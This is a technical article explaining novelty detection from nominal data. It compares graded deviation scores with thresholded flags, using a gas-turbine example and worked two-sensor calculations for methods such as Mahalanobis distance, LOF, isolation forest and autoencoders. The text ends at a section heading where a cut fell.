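# Novelty Detection from Nominal Data: Graded Deviation Scores and Binary Flags

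## Nominal data, deviation scores and flags

Novelty detection, a branch of statistics and machine learning, identifies observations unlike anything in a set of training data. The training data are usually nominal, which means that engineers recorded them while the system behaved normally. A model fitted to nominal data assigns each new observation a deviation score, a number that grows as the observation departs further from those data. Operators can use the score itself, or they can compare it with a threshold and keep only a binary flag, normal or anomalous. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) list many uses, including network security, fraud detection, medical diagnosis, industrial damage detection and astronomy.

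A gas turbine in a power station can run for years without a failure. Sensors continuously log its pressures, temperatures and rotor speed, and its owner would like some warning before a part breaks. Michau and Fink (2019), in *Domain Adaptation for One-Class Classification*, studied 112 such turbines, each with 24 parameters logged every five minutes for about a year, or roughly 105,000 rows per turbine. In that year, 100 of the turbines had no identifiable fault. The other twelve all had a failed stator vane (a fixed blade that redirects gas inside the compressor). The owner of one of the 100 turbines therefore has plenty of data but no example of a fault.

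### Why the training data contain no faults

With enough records of both normal and faulty running, the owner could train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, but the owner lacks enough faulty records. Manufacturers design critical machines not to fail, and operators replace parts before they break. Michau and Fink add that there are many possible faults, each extremely unlikely, so even a long record will not hold enough examples of most of them. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* that degradation often runs for months or years before anyone can observe a fault. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) points out that some factory quality tests destroy the product, so inspectors can label only a few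 items.

These problems all come from having too little data, so more data would ease them, but it would not solve the problem that Ruff and colleagues raise. Anything that is not normal is by definition an anomaly, so labelled anomalies rarely represent a single "anomaly class" that a classifier could learn. A classifier trained on the twelve vane failures would learn what vane failures look like, but that training would give no particular reason to trust it on a blocked fuel line. This motivates modelling the normal data and treating departures from the model as suspect, a strategy many authors call one-class classification. *One-Class Classification* (2013) describes it as the approach for cases where the other class is absent, poorly sampled or not well defined.

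*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that fault labels are not so hard to obtain, because repair orders and servicing records already document degraded states and engineers can extract labels from them at almost no extra cost. These archives are small (12 failure episodes in a server-cluster dataset, 21 in a water-treatment dataset), but supervised models became competitive with about that many. The objection is fair where an archive exists. It doesn't help an owner with no recorded failures, and an archive covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened, which in the turbine fleet would be one kind.

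### Novelties and faults

A novelty is an observation unlike the nominal data, whether or not anything is wrong. A fault is a defect or failure in the machine. Detectors trained on nominal data respond to novelty, but their owners care about faults, and the two can differ greatly.

Michau and Fink measured how often detectors flagged healthy data from twelve turbines that later failed. For each turbine, they trained a detector on the first two months of data and ran it on the following months, which were presumed healthy, stopping a month before an expert found the fault. They report no rate for one turbine, where the detector missed the fault. On the other eleven, the detectors flagged between 0.19% and 81.76% of healthy measurements as anomalous, and the rate was above 5% on eight of them. Michau and Fink attribute the high rates to operating conditions that varied too much for two months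 of data to cover. Jensen and colleagues make the stronger claim that a change in load or environment can produce deviations indistinguishable from those of a real fault.

A defect can also leave the data looking normal, as when a crack has not yet altered any of the 24 parameters. A defect already present during the training period is worse, because the model then learns it as part of normal behaviour. Ruff and colleagues give the example of an industrial machine that degrades unnoticed while its data are being collected, and they think it is rare in practice to be confident that a training set is clean. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), by contrast, hold in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that in many applications a clean set takes little supervision to assemble. Both could be right about different data. An inspector can see from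 a photograph that a product is undamaged but cannot see inside a running turbine, so "nominal" for turbine data means only that nobody has identified a fault.

Severity, the harm or cost a fault causes, is also a separate matter. A dead thermometer may give a temperature reading far outside the training data, and the remedy is to replace the thermometer. A vane that has begun to loosen might shift a pressure reading slightly.

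### Anomalies, outliers and other disputed words

The terms "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" are less settled. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point that falls where the probability distribution of normal behaviour has low density. They also report a finer usage, which they illustrate with cats. If the normal distribution is cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution, a LaPerm is an outlier because it is a rare breed, and a newly created breed is a novelty, which requires the modeller to update the idea of a normal cat. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

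Other authors divide the field by whether the training data contain outliers. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, uses "outlier detection" when they do and "novelty detection" when they do not. Salehi and colleagues make the same distinction but call the contaminated case "anomaly detection". According to the scikit-learn guide, outliers in the training data must not form a dense cluster, or the model will treat the cluster as normal. Novelties can form a dense cluster as long as the region was sparse in training. Twelve near-identical vane failures therefore do not hinder a detector trained on healthy turbines, but they could seriously hinder a method run on the whole mixed fleet.

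Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that "anomaly" and "novelty" differ partly in attitude, since "anomaly" suggests error or malice and "novelty" suggests something worth learning from. Trubey and Sansó (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in Extremes*, use "outlier" only for points far from the normal data and "novelty" only for points from a distribution not seen before. They also trace the habit of calling training on clean normal data "semi-supervised" to an earlier survey. Ruff and colleagues find that label confusing because they use it for settings with some labelled anomalies. In this literature, then, "semi-supervised" does not always mean that labelled anomalies were available.

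### One known distribution or many known classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are data drawn from a different probability distribution than the training data. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) define labelled test data, with inputs X and labels Y, as out of distribution when their joint distribution P(X, Y) differs from the one in training. Every row in the turbine's record has the same label, "normal", so only the distribution of the sensor readings, P(X), is left to compare. Novelty detection is then OOD detection in which the only known distribution is that of the nominal data. Salehi and colleagues describe novelty detection as the extreme case, with K = 1, of open-set recognition, in which a model learns K classes and must both sort new cases among them and detect cases that belong to none of them.

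Most research called "OOD detection" concerns classifiers with many known classes, and its results carry over only in part to novelty detection from nominal data. In a typical benchmark described by Yang and colleagues, an image classifier is trained on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset and then tested on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and images from another dataset, SVHN. It has to reject the SVHN images and still classify the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The class labels help with the rejecting, because a low probability for the most likely class is a rough sign that an image belongs to none of them. With a single class, that probability is always one, so it can't be used to reject anything. Salehi and colleagues also warn that a one-class model can trivially meet its training objective by mapping every input to "normal".

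The two settings also differ in what should raise an alarm. Mainstream OOD detection is meant to flag semantic shift, where a new class appears. The classifier should handle covariate shift, where a known class appears in unfamiliar surroundings. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, a dog in a raincoat should still count as a dog. The turbine data have no classes on which to base this distinction. A hot summer and a broken vane both appear only as a change in P(X), so the problem of telling novelty from fault arises again.

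### The score S(x) and the flag S(x) > t

The formal set-up is short. Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, assume training samples drawn independently from a nominal distribution q₀. A new observation x comes either from q₀ or from some anomalous distribution about which nothing is known. The detector is a function S that turns x into a real number, larger when x is less likely to be nominal, and the flag is the test

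S(x) > t

for a threshold t. One way to choose t is to require that the probability of S(x) > t, for x drawn from q₀, be at most some small α. This condition mentions only q₀, so nominal data suffice to set it.

S can be the distance from x to the nearest training points, or the error in a model's reconstruction of x. Ruff and colleagues define it from the density p(x) of normal data as S(x) = −T(p(x)), where T is any strictly increasing function. If T is the logarithm to base 10, densities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If T is the identity, they give −0.1, −0.01 and −0.001. The order is the same, but the second step is now a tenth of the first instead of equal to it. The density therefore determines the order of the scores, but their size depends on the choice of T.

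Almost every flag in use is produced by applying a threshold to a score of this kind. In scikit-learn, one command labels an observation 1 or −1 by applying a threshold to a raw score, and another command returns the score itself. (The sign is reversed there, so low values are abnormal.) Some methods estimate a single boundary around the normal data directly. Ruff and colleagues explain that this takes less data than estimating the full density, which amounts to estimating the boundaries at every level. Even a boundary usually supplies a score, since one can measure how far outside it a point lies. Trubey and Sansó describe the one-class support vector machine, a standard boundary method, in this way.

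So the choice between scores and flags is usually about what a monitoring system should report, what operators should act on and what researchers should evaluate, rather than which detector to use. Anyone who has S(x) can compute the flag for any threshold t, but not the reverse. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022) gives a practical reason to prefer the score: thresholds seldom stay fixed, because the data drift or company policy changes, and a score lets an operator shift the balance between missed anomalies and false alarms. But sending an engineer to the turbine is a yes-or-no decision, and a raw score of 3.0 means little to someone who has never seen the scores of healthy machines. A flag can come with a stated rate of false alarms.

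### False alarms, detections and AUROC

Suppose ten nominal observations have deviation scores of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.4, and four observations from faulty turbines have scores of 1.8, 3.0, 4.5 and 9.0. The false-alarm rate is the share of nominal observations that the threshold flags, and the detection rate is the share of observations from faulty turbines that it flags.

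| Threshold t | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4 of 10 = 40% | 4 of 4 = 100% |
| 2.5 | 2 of 10 = 20% | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| 3.5 | 0 of 10 = 0% | 2 of 4 = 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal case, with ties counting half. Here, four faults and ten nominal observations make 40 pairs. The fault at 1.8 outscores six of the nominal observations, the one at 3.0 outscores nine, and the other two outscore all ten, which makes 35 pairs and an AUROC of 35/40 = 0.875. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

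If an evaluator sees only the flags at t = 2.5, many pairs become ties and the same calculation gives 0.775. The unchanged detector still catches the same three faults and raises the same two false alarms at that threshold. The figure is lower because the flags don't preserve the order of the scores on each side of the threshold.

Michau and Fink use "false positive rate" for the share of healthy measurements flagged, which is the false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues count normal cases as the positives, so their false-positive rate is the share of anomalies classified as normal. Even a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. Michau and Fink counted a model as successful if it found the fault with a false-alarm rate under 5%, a limit they call arbitrary. With one row every five minutes, a 5% rate would flag about 14 rows a day for each healthy turbine, in an industry where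 an expert checks every alarm by hand.

AUROC compares the scores of faults with those of normal running, but not with each other. If a dead thermometer scored 9.0 and a failing vane 3.0, swapping the two scores would leave the AUROC at 0.875, and so would raising the 9.0 to 900. A high AUROC is therefore good evidence that faults rank above normal running, but no evidence that worse faults rank above milder ones or that a score twice as large means a fault twice as severe.

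Three empirical questions remain: whether the deviation score ranks observations well, whether its size tracks the severity of the fault, and whether anyone can check either of these without data from faults. The owner of the turbine that has never failed can estimate a false-alarm rate from healthy data alone, but not the detection rate or the AUROC, because both require scores from faults.

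## How detectors trained on nominal data compute a score

Detectors trained on nominal data may measure a point's distance from the centre of the data, its distance from the nearest records, the number of cuts needed to isolate it, the error in reconstructing it, or its probability. The same point can score very differently on these measures. Suppose two sensors on a healthy machine each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they mostly rise and fall together. Three new observations are A = (2, 2), B = (2, −1) and C = (2, −2). All three pass if an operator checks each sensor separately against a limit of three standard deviations. In B and C, however, the sensors have moved in opposite directions by amounts rarely seen together on the healthy machine.

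Some methods need individual records as well as a mean and a correlation. For those, the example uses ten training records: (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), the same four with both signs reversed, and (0, 0) twice. These have exactly the means, standard deviations and correlation just given, provided the variances are computed by dividing by ten. A real detector would need many more records, but ten are easy to check by hand.

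### Mahalanobis distance

Training consists of estimating the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the nominal data. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new observation x is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For the two sensors, D² is (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.36, which gives 4.4 for A, 22.8 for B and 40 for C. A and C are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but they score differently because D² divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of the nominal data in that direction. The variance is 1.8 along the diagonal where the sensors agree and 0.2 across it. Both points have a squared deviation of 8, which lies along the diagonal for A and across it for C, so their scores are 8/1.8 and 8/0.2.

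If the nominal data are Gaussian, D² for two sensors follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 99th percentile is 9.21. Setting the threshold at that value flags about 1% of nominal observations. B and C both receive the same flag, although their scores differ (22.8 and 40).

D² has no upper limit, and doubling a deviation quadruples it. It is sensitive to the estimate of Σ in directions where the nominal data barely vary. Had the engineers estimated the correlation as 0.9 instead of 0.8, C would score 80 instead of 40, and A would hardly change. This matters for a turbine with 24 parameters because some of its sensors are likely to be near-duplicates.

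The method also uses a single ellipse to describe all normal behaviour. Suppose a sensor reads 0, 1 or 2 when a machine idles and 10, 11 or 12 under full load, with each reading equally common. The mean is 6, so a reading of 6 gets a score of zero even though the machine never produced it.

### Nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids that mistake by storing the nominal records and measuring how far a new observation lies from the closest ones. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, use the standard form, the average distance to the k nearest records, and measure distance by adding up the absolute differences on each sensor. With k = 3 and the ten training records, A scores 1.67, B 2.67 and C 3.33. Far from the data the score grows in proportion to distance, without limit.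 In the idle-and-load example, a reading of 6 is 4 away from its nearest records on either side and scores high, as it should. (NASA has built a monitoring system on a related idea, distance from clusters of nominal records.)

The nearest-neighbour score assumes nothing about the shape of the data, so it can be high for a record that continues the nominal pattern beyond the training records. A scores 1.67, while the highest score among the training records, each scored against the other nine, is 1.33. A's Mahalanobis score is unremarkable because that calculation extends the diagonal beyond the last record. A's nearest-neighbour score will stay high until someone collects nominal records near A and adds them to the training data.

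A further difficulty arises when normal behaviour is tightly regulated in one operating state and loose in another. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, illustrated it in 2000 with a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the dense one. The stray point can be closer to its neighbours than the points of the loose cluster are to theirs. No single distance limit then flags the stray without also flagging much of the loose cluster. Their remedy, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It takes three steps:

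1. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the larger of two numbers: the distance between them, and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Taking the larger one smooths out chance variation among points that are very close together.
2. The local density of p is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours.
3. LOF(p) is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of p.

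For A, with k = 3, all three reachability distances are 2, so its density is 0.5. Its neighbours have densities of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.56, which gives LOF(A) = 1.07. The nominal record at (1.5, 1.5) scores higher, at 1.19, so A no longer looks anomalous, although it did by plain distance. B scores 2.02 and C scores 2.55.

Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a cluster score close to 1, and that the more even the cluster is, the closer to 1 they score. Outside the cluster, the score grows without limit as distance from the data increases, and it grows faster when the nearest data are denser. A shift of half a degree can multiply the score several times beside a tightly controlled operating state but leave it close to 1 beside a loosely controlled one. They presented the method as an argument for measuring how much of an outlier a point is, since most earlier work had treated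 being an outlier as a yes-or-no property.

### One-class support vector machine and Deep SVDD

The one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the nominal data from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2), where d is the ordinary distance between the points after scaling. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they separate. Training assigns each record xᵢ a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and sets an offset ρ. The score is

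S(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

and the boundary runs where the score is zero. The user chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, which caps the share of training records left outside. Each weight may be at most 1/(νn) for n records. With a small ν, most weights become zero and only records near the edge of the data count. With ν = 1, the cap forces all weights to be equal, and the sum becomes a plain average of similarities to the training data.

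In that last case, the average similarity to the ten records is 0.491 at the centre, 0.150 for A, 0.069 for B and 0.015 for C, so the scores rise in the expected order. But similarity can't fall below zero, so the score can never exceed ρ. Moving from B to C adds 0.054 to the score, while moving any distance beyond C, even to a sensor reading of a million, adds at most another 0.015. A Gaussian-kernel score is therefore informative near the boundary but almost flat far outside it.

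Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the nominal data in a sphere. Deep SVDD first passes the data through a neural network φ, which is trained to place nominal records close to a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². With a single linear output, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a centre at zero, the average squared distance is the variance of z. The easiest way to reduce it is to set both weights to zero, but then every input, nominal or not, lands exactly on the centre, a failure known as hypersphere collapse. If the weight vector must instead have length 1, the smallest possible variance is 0.2, reached when z depends only on the difference between the two sensor readings. The scores are then 0 for A, 4.5 for B and 8 for C.

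The same network gives a score of 0 to (20, 20), where both sensors are far outside the range of the training data but still agree. Training reduces the network's response to whatever varies among nominal records, so the score grows only with changes that the network still responds to. If the network's activation functions level off for large inputs, the distance, and therefore the score, has an upper limit.

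Ludwig's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of a machine-learning toolkit, recommends starting with Deep SVDD and offers two variants. DROCC guards against collapse by making small adversarial changes to nominal points and penalising the network if the changed points still score as normal. Deep SAD uses a few labelled anomalies, which the owner of a turbine that has never failed doesn't have. The documentation suggests flagging records that score above the 95th percentile of normal training records. That threshold may be too low, because training has pulled those records towards the centre, and new nominal records will tend to land a little further out.

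### Isolation forest

An isolation forest, a method from 2008, relies on the fact that a few random cuts usually suffice to separate an unusual point from the rest. To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random subsample of the training data, picks a sensor at random, and cuts at a random value between that sensor's lowest and highest readings. It then repeats this on each side until every record stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A new observation follows the cuts down the tree, and h(x) is the number of cuts it passes. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, give the usual score as

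s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)),

where E[h(x)] is the average over all trees and c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary tree of n records. Dividing by c(n) makes forests built from different numbers of records comparable. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 when the path has average length.

*On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) derived an analytical expression for the score in the limit of infinitely many trees and proved that the method detects geometrically isolated points. Zheng and colleagues later derived the exact expected number of cuts for a single sensor. This number changes linearly between neighbouring training records and is constant beyond the lowest and highest records. It is constant there because every cut falls inside the range of the training data, so an observation outside that range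 always ends up on the same side as the outermost record.

For the sensor that reads 0, 1 or 2 at idle and 10, 11 or 12 under load, the formula gives the nominal reading 0 an expected depth of 2.47 cuts. Readings of −1 and −1,000 get the same depth. A reading of 6, in the middle of the gap, gets 2.71, so the forest ranks it as less anomalous than 0, which the healthy machine produced. Zheng and colleagues describe the forest as less sensitive to central anomalies than nearest-neighbour scores, but find that it adapts more easily across parameter settings.

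With two sensors, the forest also responds only indirectly to a broken correlation, because each cut uses only one sensor. For the ten records, averaging over all possible trees gives 2.97 cuts for A, 3.10 for B and 2.83 for C, against 4.83 for a point at the centre. (The count includes one extra cut for the two identical records at the centre, which no cut can separate.) The scores are 0.59, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.42. All three new observations score well above the centre, but the forest barely distinguishes them, and it ranks A above B because A lies beyond every training record on both sensors. A larger sample would include records around A and lower its score, but the response to a broken correlation would still be indirect.

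Hariri and colleagues traced such distortions to the horizontal and vertical cuts. On two separate round clusters, the standard forest also gave low scores to two empty places where the bands around the clusters crossed. A real anomaly in one of these "ghost" clusters could pass as nominal. The extended isolation forest that Hariri and colleagues proposed cuts at random angles. A single such cut, x₁ − x₂ = 2, separates B and C from all ten training records.

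*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (Donhauzer, 2026) lets the user choose which angles are more likely. It draws the direction n perpendicular to each cut from a Gaussian distribution with a covariance matrix M, instead of from one that makes all directions equally likely, and defines the forest's sensitivity in direction n as √(nᵀMn). For the two sensors, a variance of 1 across the diagonal and 0.04 along it would make the forest five times as sensitive to disagreement between the sensors as to a joint rise. An engineer who knows that disagreement is the dangerous kind of deviation could build that knowledge, which nominal data alone could not supply, into the score. Donhauzer warns that with many features, raising the setting for one may change the scores very little.

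### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses an observation into fewer numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the observation from them. Training minimises the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² between each nominal record x and its reconstruction x̂, and the score of a new observation is the same quantity. The network's limited capacity lets it learn only the regularities of the nominal data, so it should reconstruct poorly any observation that breaks them.

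The simplest autoencoder for the two sensors keeps only the average of their readings and outputs it for both. It reconstructs A with an error of 0, B as (0.5, 0.5) with an error of 4.5, and C as (0, 0) with an error of 8. The average error on nominal data is 0.2. The linear Deep SVDD gave the same scores. It kept the direction in which the nominal data vary least, and the autoencoder's error comes from discarding that same direction.

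So the autoencoder can miss the same kind of deviation. It rebuilds (20, 20) without error, although that point's squared Mahalanobis distance is 444. The error grows as an observation moves away from the surface that the decoder can reproduce, but it need not grow as the observation moves along that surface. A nonlinear network bends the surface, and training does not determine where the surface goes beyond the range of the training data. Compressing too little makes detection worse, because an autoencoder that kept two numbers could copy any pair of readings and would then give every observation a score of 0.

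Newer methods often hide part of an observation and score how hard the hidden part is to predict from the rest. Zhang and colleagues do this for categorical, mixed and text data. They train a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden values, on nominal records only. To score a new record, they hide random sets of its values, find the probability p that the model assigns to each true value, and average the surprisals, −log p, over many sets. The method had the best average rank on fourteen tabular datasets, ahead of twelve baselines.

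A continuous analogue is easy to compute for the two sensors. When sensor 1 reads 2, the expected reading of sensor 2 is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The sensor 2 reading is 0.7 standard deviations from the expected value for A, 4.3 for B and 6 for C. Averaging the surprisal over hiding each sensor in turn gives 0.6 for A, 10.5 for B and 18.4 for C. This version also detects (20, 20), because when sensor 1 reads 20, the expected reading of sensor 2 is 16.

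Zhang and colleagues built a synthetic test around the same kind of broken relation. Each nominal record has 40 binary values, which are noisy copies of one hidden coin toss, with 8% of them flipped. In the anomalies, one value copies the opposite of the toss. That value still equals 1 in half of the anomalies, so checking it alone would not reveal the change. If the other 39 values make the coin toss clear, the average surprisal of the altered value rises from about 0.3 to 2.3.

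### Likelihood under a density model

The usual score from a model of the nominal density p(x) is −log p(x). For a Gaussian model of the two sensors, this equals 1.33 + D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the two scores rank observations identically. A, B and C score 3.5, 12.7 and 21.3. Because the scale is logarithmic, the difference between B and C means that the modeled density is about 5,500 times higher at B than at C.

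Real nominal data are seldom Gaussian, and a normalizing flow extends the calculation to other shapes. It learns an invertible function f that turns the data into standard Gaussian noise z = f(x), and computes the density as

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. For the two sensors a suitable flow is z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6. It sends A to (2, 0.7), B to (2, −4.3) and C to (2, −6). Their squared distances from zero are the three Mahalanobis values, 4.4, 22.8 and 40. A trained flow replaces this formula with a neural network, so the score can follow curved or branching data, but its growth far from the training records depends on how the network extrapolates.

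Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to nominal data during training. Most do not give p(x) directly, so detectors use substitutes such as the error in removing the noise. Another substitute, diffusion time estimation, treats a new observation as a nominal record with noise added and estimates how much. For the two sensors, the variance of added noise that makes the observation most likely is 0 for A, about 2.7 for B and about 4.4 for C. The method averages over the possible noise levels instead of choosing the most likely one, and its score cannot exceed the highest level the model allows. Zhang and colleagues show that this approach fails when the corruption hides values, because every complete record then gets the same estimate, so they score surprisal instead.

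Each of these scores assumes that only nominal observations have high density, but this assumption can fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a better density model can be a worse detector.

| Score | A (2, 2) | B (2, −1) | C (2, −2) | Far from the nominal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4.4 | 22.8 | 40 | Grows with the square of distance |
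| Average distance to 3 nearest records | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 | Grows in proportion to distance |
| Local outlier factor | 1.07 | 2.02 | 2.55 | Grows, at a rate set by the nearest data |
| One-class SVM, equal weights | ρ − 0.150 | ρ − 0.069 | ρ − 0.015 | Levels off at ρ |
| Isolation forest | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 | Constant |
| Reconstruction error, one number kept | 0 | 4.5 | 8 | Grows only away from the diagonal |
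| −log density, Gaussian | 3.5 | 12.7 | 21.3 | Grows with the square of distance |

Every method here except the isolation forest ranks A, B and C in the same order, but the relative spacing of the scores differs between methods. C scores 1.8 times as high as B by squared Mahalanobis distance and 1.3 times as high by local outlier factor. The methods use no fault data, so neither ratio can measure damage.

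### Classifier confidence and distributional novelty

A classifier with several known classes can provide a novelty score without any new training. The classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A low maximum softmax probability is a sign of novelty. The energy score, −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) for logits fₖ, is high when all the logits are low. Feature-based scores use the Mahalanobis distance between the classifier's internal representation of the input, just before the logits, and the nearest class mean.

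Maximum softmax probability measures the classifier's confidence in its choice among the known classes, which can be high even for an input unlike anything in the training data. Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell low load from high load on the two-sensor machine, and sensor 1 alone is enough to separate them. The classifier might learn a logit of 0 for low load and 3x₁ for high load. Since sensor 1 reads 2 in observations A, B and C, all three receive a probability of 99.8% for high load and the same energy. The classifier ignores sensor 2, where the novelty is, because it didn't need that sensor to separate the classes. A healthy record at (0, 0) gets 50% for each class, so it scores as more novel than A, B or C.

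Li and colleagues found both errors in image classifiers. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, detectors that used logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of novel images on average across 14 models trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The classifiers gave uncertain predictions for ordinary images that showed several objects, and the scores separated these images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Feature distances can also fail. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced similar features for dogs and cats, and the Mahalanobis distance on those features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

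Li and colleagues tested logit-based scores on the "Striped" class from a collection of texture photographs, a class that ImageNet does not include. The scores distinguished these photographs from ordinary ImageNet pictures about as well as chance, and the classifiers were as confident about the stripes as about familiar objects.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, used the same textures to test whether the novelty could still be recovered from a classifier's outputs. They mixed a small share of striped images into batches of ordinary ones and applied a method called SPARKER to the 1,000 outputs of ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. SPARKER fits a few Gaussian bumps where a batch contains more or fewer points than a reference set of nominal data, then checks whether the total imbalance is larger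 than in batches known to be clean. When 1% of the images were striped and the false-alarm rate was 5%, SPARKER detected 46% of the contaminated batches. Methods designed to find points far outside the nominal data, such as nearest-neighbour distance and low likelihood, detected fewer than 20%.

The bumps also showed where the striped images fell in the network's outputs. ResNet50 classified the centres of the two most relevant bumps as "zebra", and the ordinary images that SPARKER wrongly selected also had stripes. The network had evidently learned about stripes to recognise animals and fabrics, so it could confidently assign a striped texture to a known class. The novelty was that unusually many images fell in one region of the outputs, which the confidence of any single prediction does not reveal.

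The main experiment had no classifier-confidence baseline, so the evidence that confidence fails on stripes comes from Li and colleagues. SPARKER trains on the batch it is testing, so it needs a collection of new observations and cannot score the first odd reading from a turbine as it arrives. At 1% contamination, it still missed more than half of the batches.

Current research on image classifiers mostly still scores one observation at a time and looks for better ways to use the features. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much adding a new image would increase the diversity of the training features. They compute this for the most probable classes and weight the results by the classifier's probabilities. The method performs well even with 1% of the training data, and it requires less computation than Mahalanobis scores because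 it keeps only one main direction per class instead of a full covariance matrix. The score is continuous, and they apply a threshold only for evaluation. But any score computed from a classifier's features depends on what the classifier has learned to represent, so if the network represents dogs as cats, the features contain little information for telling them apart.

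## Mathematical arguments about the order and size of scores

Even an engineer who knew the exact probability density of the nominal data would have to decide how a deviation score should use it. The usual choice is to rank observations by density and treat those with the lowest density as the most anomalous. Mathematical arguments support this choice only in part, because they don't determine the size of the scores, and even the order depends on how the engineer chose to record the data.

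### Density level sets and minimum-volume sets

The case for ranking by density starts from the minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a given share of the nominal data, say 95%. A detector can treat everything outside that region as abnormal. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, explain that this set is a density level set, the region where the density exceeds some cut-off. If a region included a patch of low density and left out an equally probable patch of high density, swapping the two would shrink the region without changing its total probability.

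If a sensor measures the power of a machine's vibration and healthy readings x follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, their density is e^(−x) and their average is 1. The smallest region containing 95% of healthy readings runs from 0 to 3.0. A region that leaves out 2.5% at each end is longer, running from 0.03 to 3.69.

Other percentages give other regions, nested one inside another. A flag shows which side of one boundary an observation falls on, while a graded score places it among all the boundaries. Clémençon and Thomas call a score optimal if every one of its regions is as small as possible. A plot of these sizes is called a mass-volume curve. They prove that the optimal scores are essentially the density and its strictly increasing transformations. With the sign reversed so that high scores mean abnormal, x, x² and eˣ are all optimal for the vibration sensor, but they make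 the score for a reading of 6 two, four and about 20 times the score for a reading of 3, respectively.

### Scores calibrated by rarity

*A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) seeks scores whose size is meaningful as well as their order. It replaces the density at x with its density quantile, the share of nominal observations that have a lower density than x. For the vibration sensor, the quantile is 5% at a reading of 3 and 0.25% at a reading of 6. Every strictly increasing transformation of the density gives the same quantiles because it preserves the ranks. Unlike a raw score, a quantile can be interpreted directly, so 0.25% means that about one healthy reading in 400 is more unusual.

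Menon and Williamson require accurate quantiles only in the anomalous tail. Values outside the tail need only be higher than those inside it. The number of samples needed to estimate a whole density can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and operators have little use for fine distinctions among ordinary readings.

The simplest way to estimate a quantile is to count how many nominal observations look more abnormal than the new one. This works badly in the far tail, where alarms are raised. Under the Gaussian model of two correlated sensors used earlier, about one healthy observation in 88,000 is rarer than B = (2, −1), and about one in 485 million is rarer than C = (2, −2). A dataset of 105,000 rows, a year's worth for one of Michau and Fink's turbines, would hold about one row rarer than B and almost certainly none rarer than C. Counting therefore gives C and everything beyond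 it a quantile of zero. A formula for the Gaussian tail would give them different quantiles, but there is not enough data to check it that far out.

### How the order depends on the choice of variables

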